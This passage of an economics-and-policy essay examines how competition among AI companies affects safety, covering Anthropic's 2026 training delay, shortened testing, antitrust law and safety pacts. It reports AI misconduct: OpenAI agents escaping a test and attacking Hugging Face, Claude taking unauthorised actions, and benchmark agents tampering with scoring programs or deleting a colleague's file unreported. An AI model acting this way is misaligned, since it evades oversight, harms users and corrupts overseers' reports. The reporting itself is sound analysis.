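Customers can change the contest if they reward careful suppliers. Suppose each unit of safety that a lab gives up also loses it sales worth b. Each lab then gives up:

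rV / (4(1 + b))

With V = 100, r = 1 and b = 4, the sacrifice falls from 25 to 5. If customers notice only one shortcut in five, the average loss of sales falls to 0.8 and the sacrifice rises to about 14. Customers' power therefore depends on whether they can see the shortcuts. It also depends on whether they can leave, so they have more power under competition in the market. In a contest for the market, a supplier may have to please cautious customers only until it wins.

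Customers also have to care about the harm. A bank has good reason to pay for a model that keeps its records private, but less reason to pay for one that won't help strangers make a weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and that much of this harm falls on third parties. It adds that firms investing heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage against faster rivals. So buyers are likely to reward reliability and security more than protection against rare disasters.

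Even customers' preference for safe products can encourage firms to rush. Choi and colleagues point out that part of the first firm's extra market share could come from this preference, because its product has survived a period of real use while a newcomer's may still be risky. But the firm gains this advantage by releasing its product before anyone knows whether it is safe. Independent testing could let a slower firm earn the same trust without testing its product on the public.

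### A monopolist's reasons to be careful

A monopolist has more time, since no rival will take its customers if it delays. In the example from Choi and colleagues, it would test its product first, because an early release loses 10 on average and brings no extra market share later. This assumes the company must pay 1,000 for an accident. If it had to pay only 500, releasing an untested product would earn 40 on average, so it would release early even without a competitor.

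If testing is perfect, a monopolist that earns 100 per period from a safe product and pays 100L for an accident tests only when the chance of danger is above 1/(1 + L). That threshold is 9% if an accident costs the monopolist 1,000 and 17% if it costs 500. Suppose the public also gains 300 per period from a safe product, and an unsafe one causes 10,000 in total harm. Testing would then be best for society whenever the chance of danger was above about 4%, and the monopolist would use the same threshold only if it had to pay 2,500 for an accident.

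Liability may never match the harm from a catastrophe, because no company can pay more in damages than it is worth. A monopolist still has some reason to be careful, since a large enough disaster would destroy its business. It also can't blame the danger on a rival. But customers can't punish it for smaller failures by switching suppliers, and regulators have no other supplier to compare it with.

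## How AI companies have traded safety against speed

Contest theory predicts that a company will resist even a short delay if the market for foundation models is about to tip. If several suppliers will coexist for years, a delay costs the company little more than the missed sales. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $500 million a month. In a market with lasting rivals, a six-week delay would cost about $750 million. If the delay also cut the company's chance of winning a $100 billion market by five percentage points, it would cost another $5 billion in expected value.

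The behavior of AI companies since 2023 is only a rough test of these predictions, because each company acts on its own guess about the market, and a leader with a secure lead can wait without much risk in either kind of market.

### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

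Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The previous winter supports his view, since Google twice took the lead and lost it within a month. But Anthropic kept selling its current models, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, so it lost no sales to the delay at the time.

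Moving staff to safety work may be a larger sacrifice. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models.

Anthropic's shares, which had been publicly traded since 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Investors did not behave as if the delay might lose the company the market, but this is only weak evidence that they expected lasting competition. Nolan mentions rumours that weekend, unconfirmed by the company, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Investors may also have thought that Anthropic's lead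 was secure, or that a more careful company was less likely to face an expensive accident.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much the delay changed Anthropic's plans. Under StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the commenter Archimedes asked whether the company had simply finished a round of pretraining and would use the computing power for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another commenter replied that a false public claim would probably bring out a whistleblower. A record of Anthropic's planned and actual chip use would be better evidence than either argument.

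### How much time the delay buys

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026) reports this figure in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and thinks it is slightly too low. The figure is so small mainly because Anthropic's research continues. If algorithms become six times as efficient every year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, six weeks of progress lets the company get about 23% more out of the same computing power. A run that starts in January can therefore make up some of the lost time.

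Amodei's stated aim was to make the next model safer and harder to steal, whereas the figure measures when dangerous AI arrives. A six-week delay would achieve little if its only benefit were to postpone dangerous AI by two or three days. It could be far more valuable if the extra work prevented a theft of the weights.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Amodei wants a legal minimum of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

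| Waiting period | Lifland: delay to full automation of AI research | Lifland: delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Gould and Bostock: delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

The last column comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which used the AI Futures Project's model. Gould and Bostock explain that a waiting period has a limited effect because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. All these figures assume the waiting period applies throughout the acceleration, but Anthropic has called its own version an experiment.

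Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait absurdly inadequate. Even if research stopped completely during each wait, six generations of models would add only 84 days of delay. Lifland calls the commitment "non-negligible" and sees some value in practising the method. Both can be right, since a delay that a company with lasting rivals can easily bear may still be far too short for the danger.

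### Models held back from sale

Anthropic made a more direct commercial sacrifice by pausing the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. Amodei said the company's misuse classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content, were not yet good enough for more capable models. According to Johnson, Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened monitoring.

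In the best-known restricted release, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, citing a leap in hacking ability. The organisations were to use it to secure their software under a programme called Project Glasswing. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. On 9 June Anthropic put Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that send some requests to a weaker model.

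Anthropic therefore waited about two months when it may have been seven months ahead in the skill that worried it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a company with such a lead can be careful and still win, even if the winner takes everything, so the restriction is not evidence that Anthropic expected to share the market. The restriction also helped Anthropic commercially by keeping rivals from distilling the model.

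Other slowdowns in 2026 followed accidents. In July OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Sam Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports a similar pause at Anthropic.

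| When in 2026 | Company | What it held back | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to June | Anthropic | General sale of Mythos-class models | Hacking ability |
| July | OpenAI | Model training | Attack on Hugging Face by its agents |
| By 1 September | Anthropic | Some training | Unauthorised actions by Claude |
| Autumn | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Weak misuse classifiers |
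| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of the next model | Higher standard of security and alignment |

After an accident, a company has more to lose by rushing, so a pause then is weak evidence of what it would do in a year without one. Governments can also force a delay. Parekh (2026) writes in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June and then restricted OpenAI's.

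Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, called the pauses that summer a good first step but told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Most of the voluntary cases come from Anthropic, whose founders created it to make AI safer, so they may reflect one company's priorities more than the market.

Amodei argues that competition can spread good practice. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but admits that it works best for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic makes its rivals race towards superintelligence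 as well as towards better practices, and that its best practices are still inadequate. Amodei's examples are about hiring, so even if he is right, they don't show that customers also reward safety.

### Shorter tests and late documents

OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) that it had spent eight months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before launching the model, partly because it feared that a competitive race would lower safety standards.

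OpenAI gave its testers much less time in 2025 than it had two years earlier. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that staff and outside groups had just days to test the company's latest models, and that some testers of o3 had less than a week. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some of its dangerous capabilities only two months into testing. METR wrote that it had evaluated o3 in a relatively short time.

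OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient and that it had balanced speed and thoroughness well. That could be partly true, since a short testing period can cover as much as a long one if software does in a day what once took people a month. But automated tests mainly catch problems that somebody has already thought of, and the GPT-4 tester was describing dangers that people found by exploring.

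Some companies also launched models without publishing safety documents at the time. On 25 March 2025, Google released the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called experimental. It published the model card, which describes the model's tests and limits, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July, and its model card is dated 20 August.

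Google said it had tested Gemini before release, and a late document doesn't prove otherwise. But customers and outside researchers could not check the results while deciding whether to use the model, which weakens any reward for careful suppliers.

By late 2026 at least one company was publishing its system card more promptly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, the date the testing company Gray Swan gives for the model. The reason may be California's SB 53 rather than competition. The law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish such information by the time they deploy a new frontier model.

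These cases fit the prediction that competition shortens testing, but they don't establish it. Between 2023 and 2025 the number of rivals grew, and so did the number of releases, the use of automated tests and developers' experience with similar models. A comparison of two dates can't separate the effects of these changes. Comparing how long a company tests when a rival is about to launch with how long it tests at other times would help.

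### Promises that depend on rivals

Companies' written policies give more direct evidence that rivalry affects safety, because in them the companies say what they would do if others were less careful. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, covers the case in which another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements, on four conditions:

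- It must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done.
- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must acknowledge the change publicly.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The reasoning is that one company's caution achieves less once the danger is available elsewhere. If a rival's model already gives criminals nearly everything they need, OpenAI loses customers by refusing the same requests and prevents little harm. The last condition is meant to stop a race to the bottom. If OpenAI's safeguards score 10 and a rival's score 4, OpenAI could go down to 5 but not to 3. The condition limits how far OpenAI can lower its safeguards in response to a rival, but it still lets the least careful company pull the others most of the way down.

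Anthropic had a similar clause in a footnote to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024. If a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little to the risk. In that case, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3 of its safety policy, which separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. The new version dropped an earlier promise to stop training more capable models if Anthropic could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. *Time* reported that the company would still consider a delay if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral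 commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

This is close to what Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts. It also fits what happened that November, when Anthropic delayed its training while leading or sharing the lead. The policy shows that Anthropic considers its rivals when it sets its safeguards, but competition for the market and competition in the market could each give it reason to do so.

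In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement from July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic likewise said a pause would hold only if the leading companies took part and could show that they had slowed. Insiders are good witnesses to this pressure but less reliable about its size, because blaming competitors is also a convenient way to excuse their own haste.

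### Releases in the autumn of 2026

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry had to improve its models more slowly. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The companies would still need a lawful way to slow down together, and subscribers soon sued them over the idea.

Releases continued at a rapid pace. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists five models from two companies within nine days of November:

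| Date | Company | Model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November | Google | Gemini 4 Carbon |
| 12 November | Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
| 17 November | OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
| 18 November | Google | Gemini 4 Neon |

OpenAI and Google may have tested these models for months, and several may be versions of one underlying system that share most of their safety work, so the high number of releases is poor evidence that the companies skipped tests. It does show that two months of public agreement had not led them to release less often. Coexisting sellers would be expected to release models often, but a company that thought the market was about to tip would also release quickly.

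### Do coexisting sellers become equally safe?

If customers value safety and can change supplier, competition should push suppliers towards similar, high standards. In December 2026, Gray Swan published a comparison of models on reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete a task, for example by tampering with the program that scores its work. Each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and filed no report.

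| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0–19.5% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The sellers had clearly not converged on a similar rate of cheating. At 50 such tasks a day, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about once every two and a half days, and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 31 times a day. Chance may explain some small differences, since the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but it can't explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

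Competition doesn't explain the variation well either. Google's models all face the same rivals, yet they range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which covers most of the table. Differences in size, age and training method seem more likely causes. The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar view in July, after it caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Cheating rates ran from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, and the institute thought they depended largely on how the developers had trained the models, according to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026).

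The newer models in Gray Swan's table cheated less often than some older ones from the same companies. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 14.1%. Perhaps business customers complained about unreliable agents and Anthropic responded, which is how competition in the market ought to work. Or Anthropic may have found a better training method that it would have used even without competitors. To test for convergence, Gray Swan would have to repeat the comparison over several generations of models and check whether the worst suppliers catch up, and whether suppliers that stay behind lose customers.

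Competition might reduce cheating but leave safeguards against misuse weak, because buyers have less reason to pay for the protection of strangers. Three of the newest models don't fit that pattern. Gray Swan's attackers got past the safeguards on chemical weapons in 1.4% of attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% on GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% on Gemini 4 Neon. For biological weapons the rates were 2.9%, 3.3% and 6.2%. The models that cheated least also resisted misuse best, perhaps because OpenAI worked harder on both problems. But three models are far too few to settle the matter, and the order changes on other tests. Google's newest models were among the strongest against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

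Gray Swan funds its public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024. These ties are a good reason for others to repeat the tests, though they are not evidence that the results are wrong, since the company publishes its data.

### Races to publish protein structures

Researchers can't randomly assign AI companies to different kinds of market, so studying the companies' conduct alone can't isolate the effect of competition. Other fields offer better comparisons. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied biologists who compete to be first to publish a protein's structure.

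These scientists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records when a team collected its data and when it submitted the finished structure. The archive also records objective measures of quality, such as how much detail the data support and how well the structure fits the data. Hill and Stein used what was already known about each protein to predict how many citations its structure would attract. They found that the most promising proteins drew more competing teams, and that these teams finished the structures faster and at lower quality.

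Important proteins may simply be harder to work on, so Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, which receive public money to map many proteins and whose scientists have less to gain from publishing first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the quality of these groups' work should have fallen just as much on promising proteins. It fell less, which suggests that the race itself caused part of the haste. The comparison is not a true experiment, because the two kinds of scientist may also differ in methods or equipment.

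In a companion paper, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein found that teams that lost such a race to publish were only 2.5% less likely to publish at all. They were 18% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal and received about 20% fewer citations. Surveyed structural biologists expected a larger penalty.

Researchers who overestimate how much they would lose by publishing second could rush for no good reason. Suppose another month of work would raise a paper's value from 100 to 104, with a 10% chance that a rival publishes first in that month. If publishing second makes the paper worth 20% less, waiting has an expected value of 101.9, so the team should wait. If the team believes the loss would be 60%, the expected value of waiting falls to 97.8 and it publishes now. An AI company that overestimates how much it would lose by coming second would make the same mistake.

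The study is good evidence that a race for priority can lower the quality of technical work even when the loser keeps much of the reward, but it can't show how much testing an AI company would skip. A poor protein structure does limited damage because another team can improve it later, whereas an AI company has to consider accidents that nobody can undo.

### Vehicle inspections and lenient testers

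Unlike the structural biologists, who were competing to be first, vehicle-testing stations compete in the market, year after year, for the same drivers. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel, examined 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 stations in New York State. The law restricts what stations can charge, so they can't attract many customers by cutting prices, but they can attract them by passing cars that ought to fail.

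Stations with more local rivals passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. If a returning customer is worth $200, and failing a car raises the chance of losing its owner by 5 percentage points where rivals are few and by 20 points where there are many, an honest failure costs the station $10 on average in the first place and $40 in the second. The study also found that new stations used leniency to break into the market.

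With so many tests, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the pattern of lost customers supports the idea that drivers were shopping for a pass. But stations choose where to open, and busy areas may have both more stations and better-maintained cars. Controls cannot rule out every such difference, so the result is an association with a well-supported mechanism, which is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide.

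These customers wanted less safety because dirty exhaust harms other people. Customers of AI companies may likewise prefer a model that refuses fewer requests, and their ability to switch suppliers then rewards companies for being less safe. When a model's failures harm the customer, as when a coding agent cheats, the ability to switch should reward companies for being careful.

The inspection stations also resemble the companies that test AI models. A developer that can choose and pay its own evaluator may prefer a lenient one, and an evaluator that reports a failure risks losing more business when developers have more evaluators to choose from.

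## Can antitrust enforcement and safety agreements act in time?

The right legal response depends on which kind of competition foundation models are in. If the market is about to tip, authorities have to act before any developer is dominant, because the winner will be hard to dislodge. If several sellers will coexist, authorities have more time, and standing rules that bind all sellers matter more than a case against one. If leaders will replace one another, authorities mainly need to stop each leader from blocking the next.

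US monopoly law is least suited to a market that is about to tip. Section 2 of the Sherman Act applies to a firm that has monopoly power or is dangerously close to getting it, and there may be no such firm before a market tips. The nascent-threat doctrine from the Microsoft case protects young challengers, but only from an existing monopolist.

### Court cases and model generations

Even where the law applies, cases are slow. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 came out about eight months apart, which is one generation of models in the table.

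| Stage | Months after the government sued | Model generations |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: break-up order, June 2000 | 25 | 3 |
| Microsoft: appeal ruling, June 2001 | 37 | 5 |
| Microsoft: approval of the settlement, November 2002 | 53 | 7 |
| Google: liability ruling, August 2024 | 46 | 6 |
| Google: ruling on remedies, September 2025 | 58 | 7 |
| Google: remedies take effect, February 2026 | 63 | 8 |

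Netscape agreed to sell itself to AOL only six months after the Microsoft suit began. A remedy that arrives seven generations late is of little use to a challenger like that, but it can still help later ones. The Justice Department sued Google two years before ChatGPT was released, and because the case was still running in 2025, Judge Mehta could extend the remedies to Gemini.

Authorities also have faster tools. They can review a merger before it closes, and some can order a company to suspend a practice while they investigate it. In December 2025 Italy's competition authority told Meta to suspend the WhatsApp terms that shut out rival chatbots, about two months after Meta announced them. Such an order is based on less evidence than a final ruling, so it is more likely to be wrong, but it is much easier to reverse than a break-up.

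### What authorities are looking at

Most official inquiries concern the businesses around the models. In the US, the Justice Department is examining Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began a broad inquiry into Microsoft's cloud, software and AI businesses in late 2024. The European Commission opened two cases in December 2025, one on Meta's WhatsApp terms and one on Google's use of publishers' articles and YouTube videos in its AI products.

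The UK's Competition and Markets Authority gave Google "strategic market status" in search in October 2025, nine months after it began investigating. The status lets the regulator set rules for Google's conduct without first proving that Google broke the law. It covers AI Overviews but not the Gemini assistant.

Private plaintiffs have brought cases too. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports on users who sued Microsoft for making OpenAI use only its cloud. The judge threw out their antitrust claim but refused to send the rest of the case to arbitration.

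It makes sense to watch distribution and chips, since customers seem to be tied more firmly to defaults and platforms than to the models. But the best argument for expecting a single winner is that the leader's AI will speed up the leader's own research. Competition law can do almost nothing about that, because a monopoly won with a better product is legal.

### Open markets and safety standards

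Vipra and Korinek proposed in 2023 that authorities do two things at once. First, they should keep the market for the most capable models open to newcomers by watching for predatory pricing, lobbying to keep rivals out, and developers that use their models to take over the products built on them. Second, regulators may need to treat the leading developers somewhat like public utilities, setting standards for safety, privacy, reliability and interoperability, keeping prices reasonable, and requiring disclosure and equal access.

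The proposal's two parts depend on each other. Vipra and Korinek note that developers in a concentrated market may give more weight to safety risks because they are under less pressure to hurry. Opening the market could therefore make the safety problem worse unless the standards hold. The contest models with more labs also suggest this risk. But concentration also has dangers. If most of the economy ran on one model, a single flaw would spread throughout it, and a dominant developer might capture its regulator.

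### Doing nothing for now

Goldstein and Salib suggest that even if some AI developers acquire market power, the best remedy may be "nothing, at least for now". They rely on Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt's work on how temporary monopoly profits reward innovation, much as a patent does. They think that regulating prices and quality as governments do for utilities would be especially harmful.

The cost of waiting depends on how long a monopoly lasts. In the earlier Cournot example, a sole supplier charges $8 for something that costs $2 to produce. Customers buy less than they would at $2, and the lost purchases would have been worth $18 billion a year more than they cost to supply. If rivals catch up in six months, the total loss is $9 billion, and a better model may be worth that much. If they take ten years, the loss is $180 billion.

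Goldstein and Salib describe the opposing case, which is that delay ignores harm already happening and that a monopolist will fight regulation harder once it has consolidated its position. Suppose early action prevents a loss of 100 if the market would otherwise tip, and loses innovation worth 10 if it would not. Acting early is worthwhile if the chance of tipping is above 9%. If the lost innovation is worth 50, the chance must be above one in three. So people who agree on the chance of tipping can still disagree about what to do. Goldstein and Salib's advice is about market power, and it leaves room for safety rules that apply regardless of the number of suppliers.

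### Bidding on safety terms

A government could also adapt Demsetz's auction by offering something developers want, such as a large public contract or subsidised computing power, and judging the bids on safety as well as price. Suppose developer A offers its model for $1.00 per unit with 30 days of independent testing before each release, and developer B offers its model for $1.20 with 90 days. If the government values each day of testing at half a cent per unit, it subtracts 15 cents from A's price and 45 cents from B's. B wins because its adjusted price is 75 cents, compared with 85 cents for A.

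Williamson's objection to franchise auctions applies more strongly to safety than to price. Anyone can check a price, but the right tests for next year's models depend on abilities no model has yet, so the contract can't list them. The winner would negotiate them later, when the government already relied on its product, much as Focus Cable negotiated the price of its fuller service in Oakland. Rebidding with every generation would help, since a model doesn't last for decades as a cable network does. But a developer that won computing power in one auction would have an advantage in the next. Awarding contracts to several developers that meet the safety terms would avoid creating a monopoly.

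| Proposal | If one supplier will win | If several will coexist | If leaders will replace one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the market open | Useful only before the market tips | Mostly a matter of mergers and distribution | Most useful, since each challenger needs a route to customers |
| Set safety and quality standards | Needed, because customers can't leave | Needed, so that no seller gains by being careless | Needed, and must cover any model above a set capability, since the leader changes |
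| Do nothing for now | Risky, because later action may come too late | Reasonable for prices, but no help with safety | Reasonable while each lead is short |
| Take bids on safety terms | Strongest case, if the auction comes before the market tips | Works as ordinary purchasing, with several winners | Needs a new auction for every generation |

### Agreements among competitors

Companies can reach an agreement in weeks, far sooner than a court can rule. However, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and it applies to competitors of any size. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as price fixing, under the "per se" rule. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

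The antitrust risk of a safety agreement depends on what the companies agree to do. Telling rivals about a newly found security flaw hardly affects competition. Testing one another's models is also fairly low-risk, as long as the companies don't exchange prices or launch dates. A common safety standard is riskier, because it can shut out a rival that can't meet it. An agreement to delay new models carries the most risk, since it looks like an agreement to limit output.

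Safety is an uncertain defence because of *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court held that a defendant can't justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is unreasonable. AI developers who agree to slow down because racing is dangerous would be arguing much the same thing. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) says the decision arguably stops courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition, and that antitrust agencies lack the expertise to do so.

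Developers would do better to argue that their agreement helps competition, for instance because a shared test lets customers compare models. That argument would be easier to make for joint testing than for a pause.

Another of the Chamber's experts points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed the annual meeting of a fire-safety association with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its code. They won the vote by 394 to 390.

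### The subscribers' suit

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs want an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss they prove).

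The complaint relies on public statements. On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed the same day. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's answer as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

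The plaintiffs do not say that the safety concerns are fake. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs accept any company's right to slow down by itself, which would cover Anthropic's training delay in November. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

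The suit is at an early stage, and the plaintiffs must prove two difficult things. The first is that the companies made an agreement. Companies that act alike or praise the same idea have not necessarily done so, though Lehane's remark about joint work helps the plaintiffs. The second is that the agreement harmed subscribers, which is hard to show because OpenAI and Google released five models within nine days that November.

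### A waiver or guidance

Amodei wrote that the government should mediate discussions between the companies "or at least enable" them, and that it need not take part. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies as seeking a broad exemption from Congress and regulators that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Permission to talk about safety is much narrower than permission to delay products together, and some of the dispute comes from treating them as the same.

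*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026. Congress had still not enacted an exemption when the subscribers sued.

Most of the experts the Chamber consulted opposed an exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One worried that technology would soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw guidance. Others suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan they have described. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

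There is little current guidance on collaboration between competitors. The Biden administration withdrew the 2000 guidelines, including the safe harbours that ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) calls important. The two agencies were still working on a replacement in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warns that the legal risk may deter even clearly beneficial cooperation. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, adds that this harm is hard to see because it consists of projects that never happen. Lehane's remark shows that the risk has not deterred everyone.

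The Justice Department can state in a letter what it will do, but private plaintiffs can still sue for treble damages, a weakness of guidance that the subscribers' suit exposes. An exemption would block such suits. A middle course would be to limit damages to the actual loss, as US law already does for joint research ventures that notify the government. Lawfare suggests that Congress could amend existing frameworks to protect safety work, or copy the antitrust exemption for sharing cybersecurity information.

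None of these measures would cover everyone who matters. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that Europe has nobody to ask for an equivalent waiver. An American agreement would not bind Chinese developers, whose best open model was only about three months behind in December. A long pause by American companies alone would let them catch up.

### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

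Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said on 15 September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that he thinks such companies are asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request a ruse and proposes another way to structure safety talks.

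A rule can protect incumbents without anyone intending it to. If safety testing costs every developer $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 25% for one with $200 million. If the smaller company leaves the market because of that cost, the incumbents face less competition.

One answer is to apply the costly requirements only to the most capable models, whose developers already spend far more on research and training than they would on compliance. Small developers would then be exempt until they reached the frontier. A rule that helps incumbents can still prevent accidents, so the companies' motives do not determine whether it is worth having.

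Ferguson's worry is more convincing about a private agreement than about regulation. In a private agreement, the incumbents decide who takes part and how long new models must wait. If a regulator sets the waiting period, newcomers can object before it takes effect, and the rule binds every developer without requiring a deal between rivals. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* similarly proposes a safety code with continuing oversight and penalties. But writing such rules takes time, and Amodei warned in September that in as little as six months, AI agents might be able to shut down the internet.
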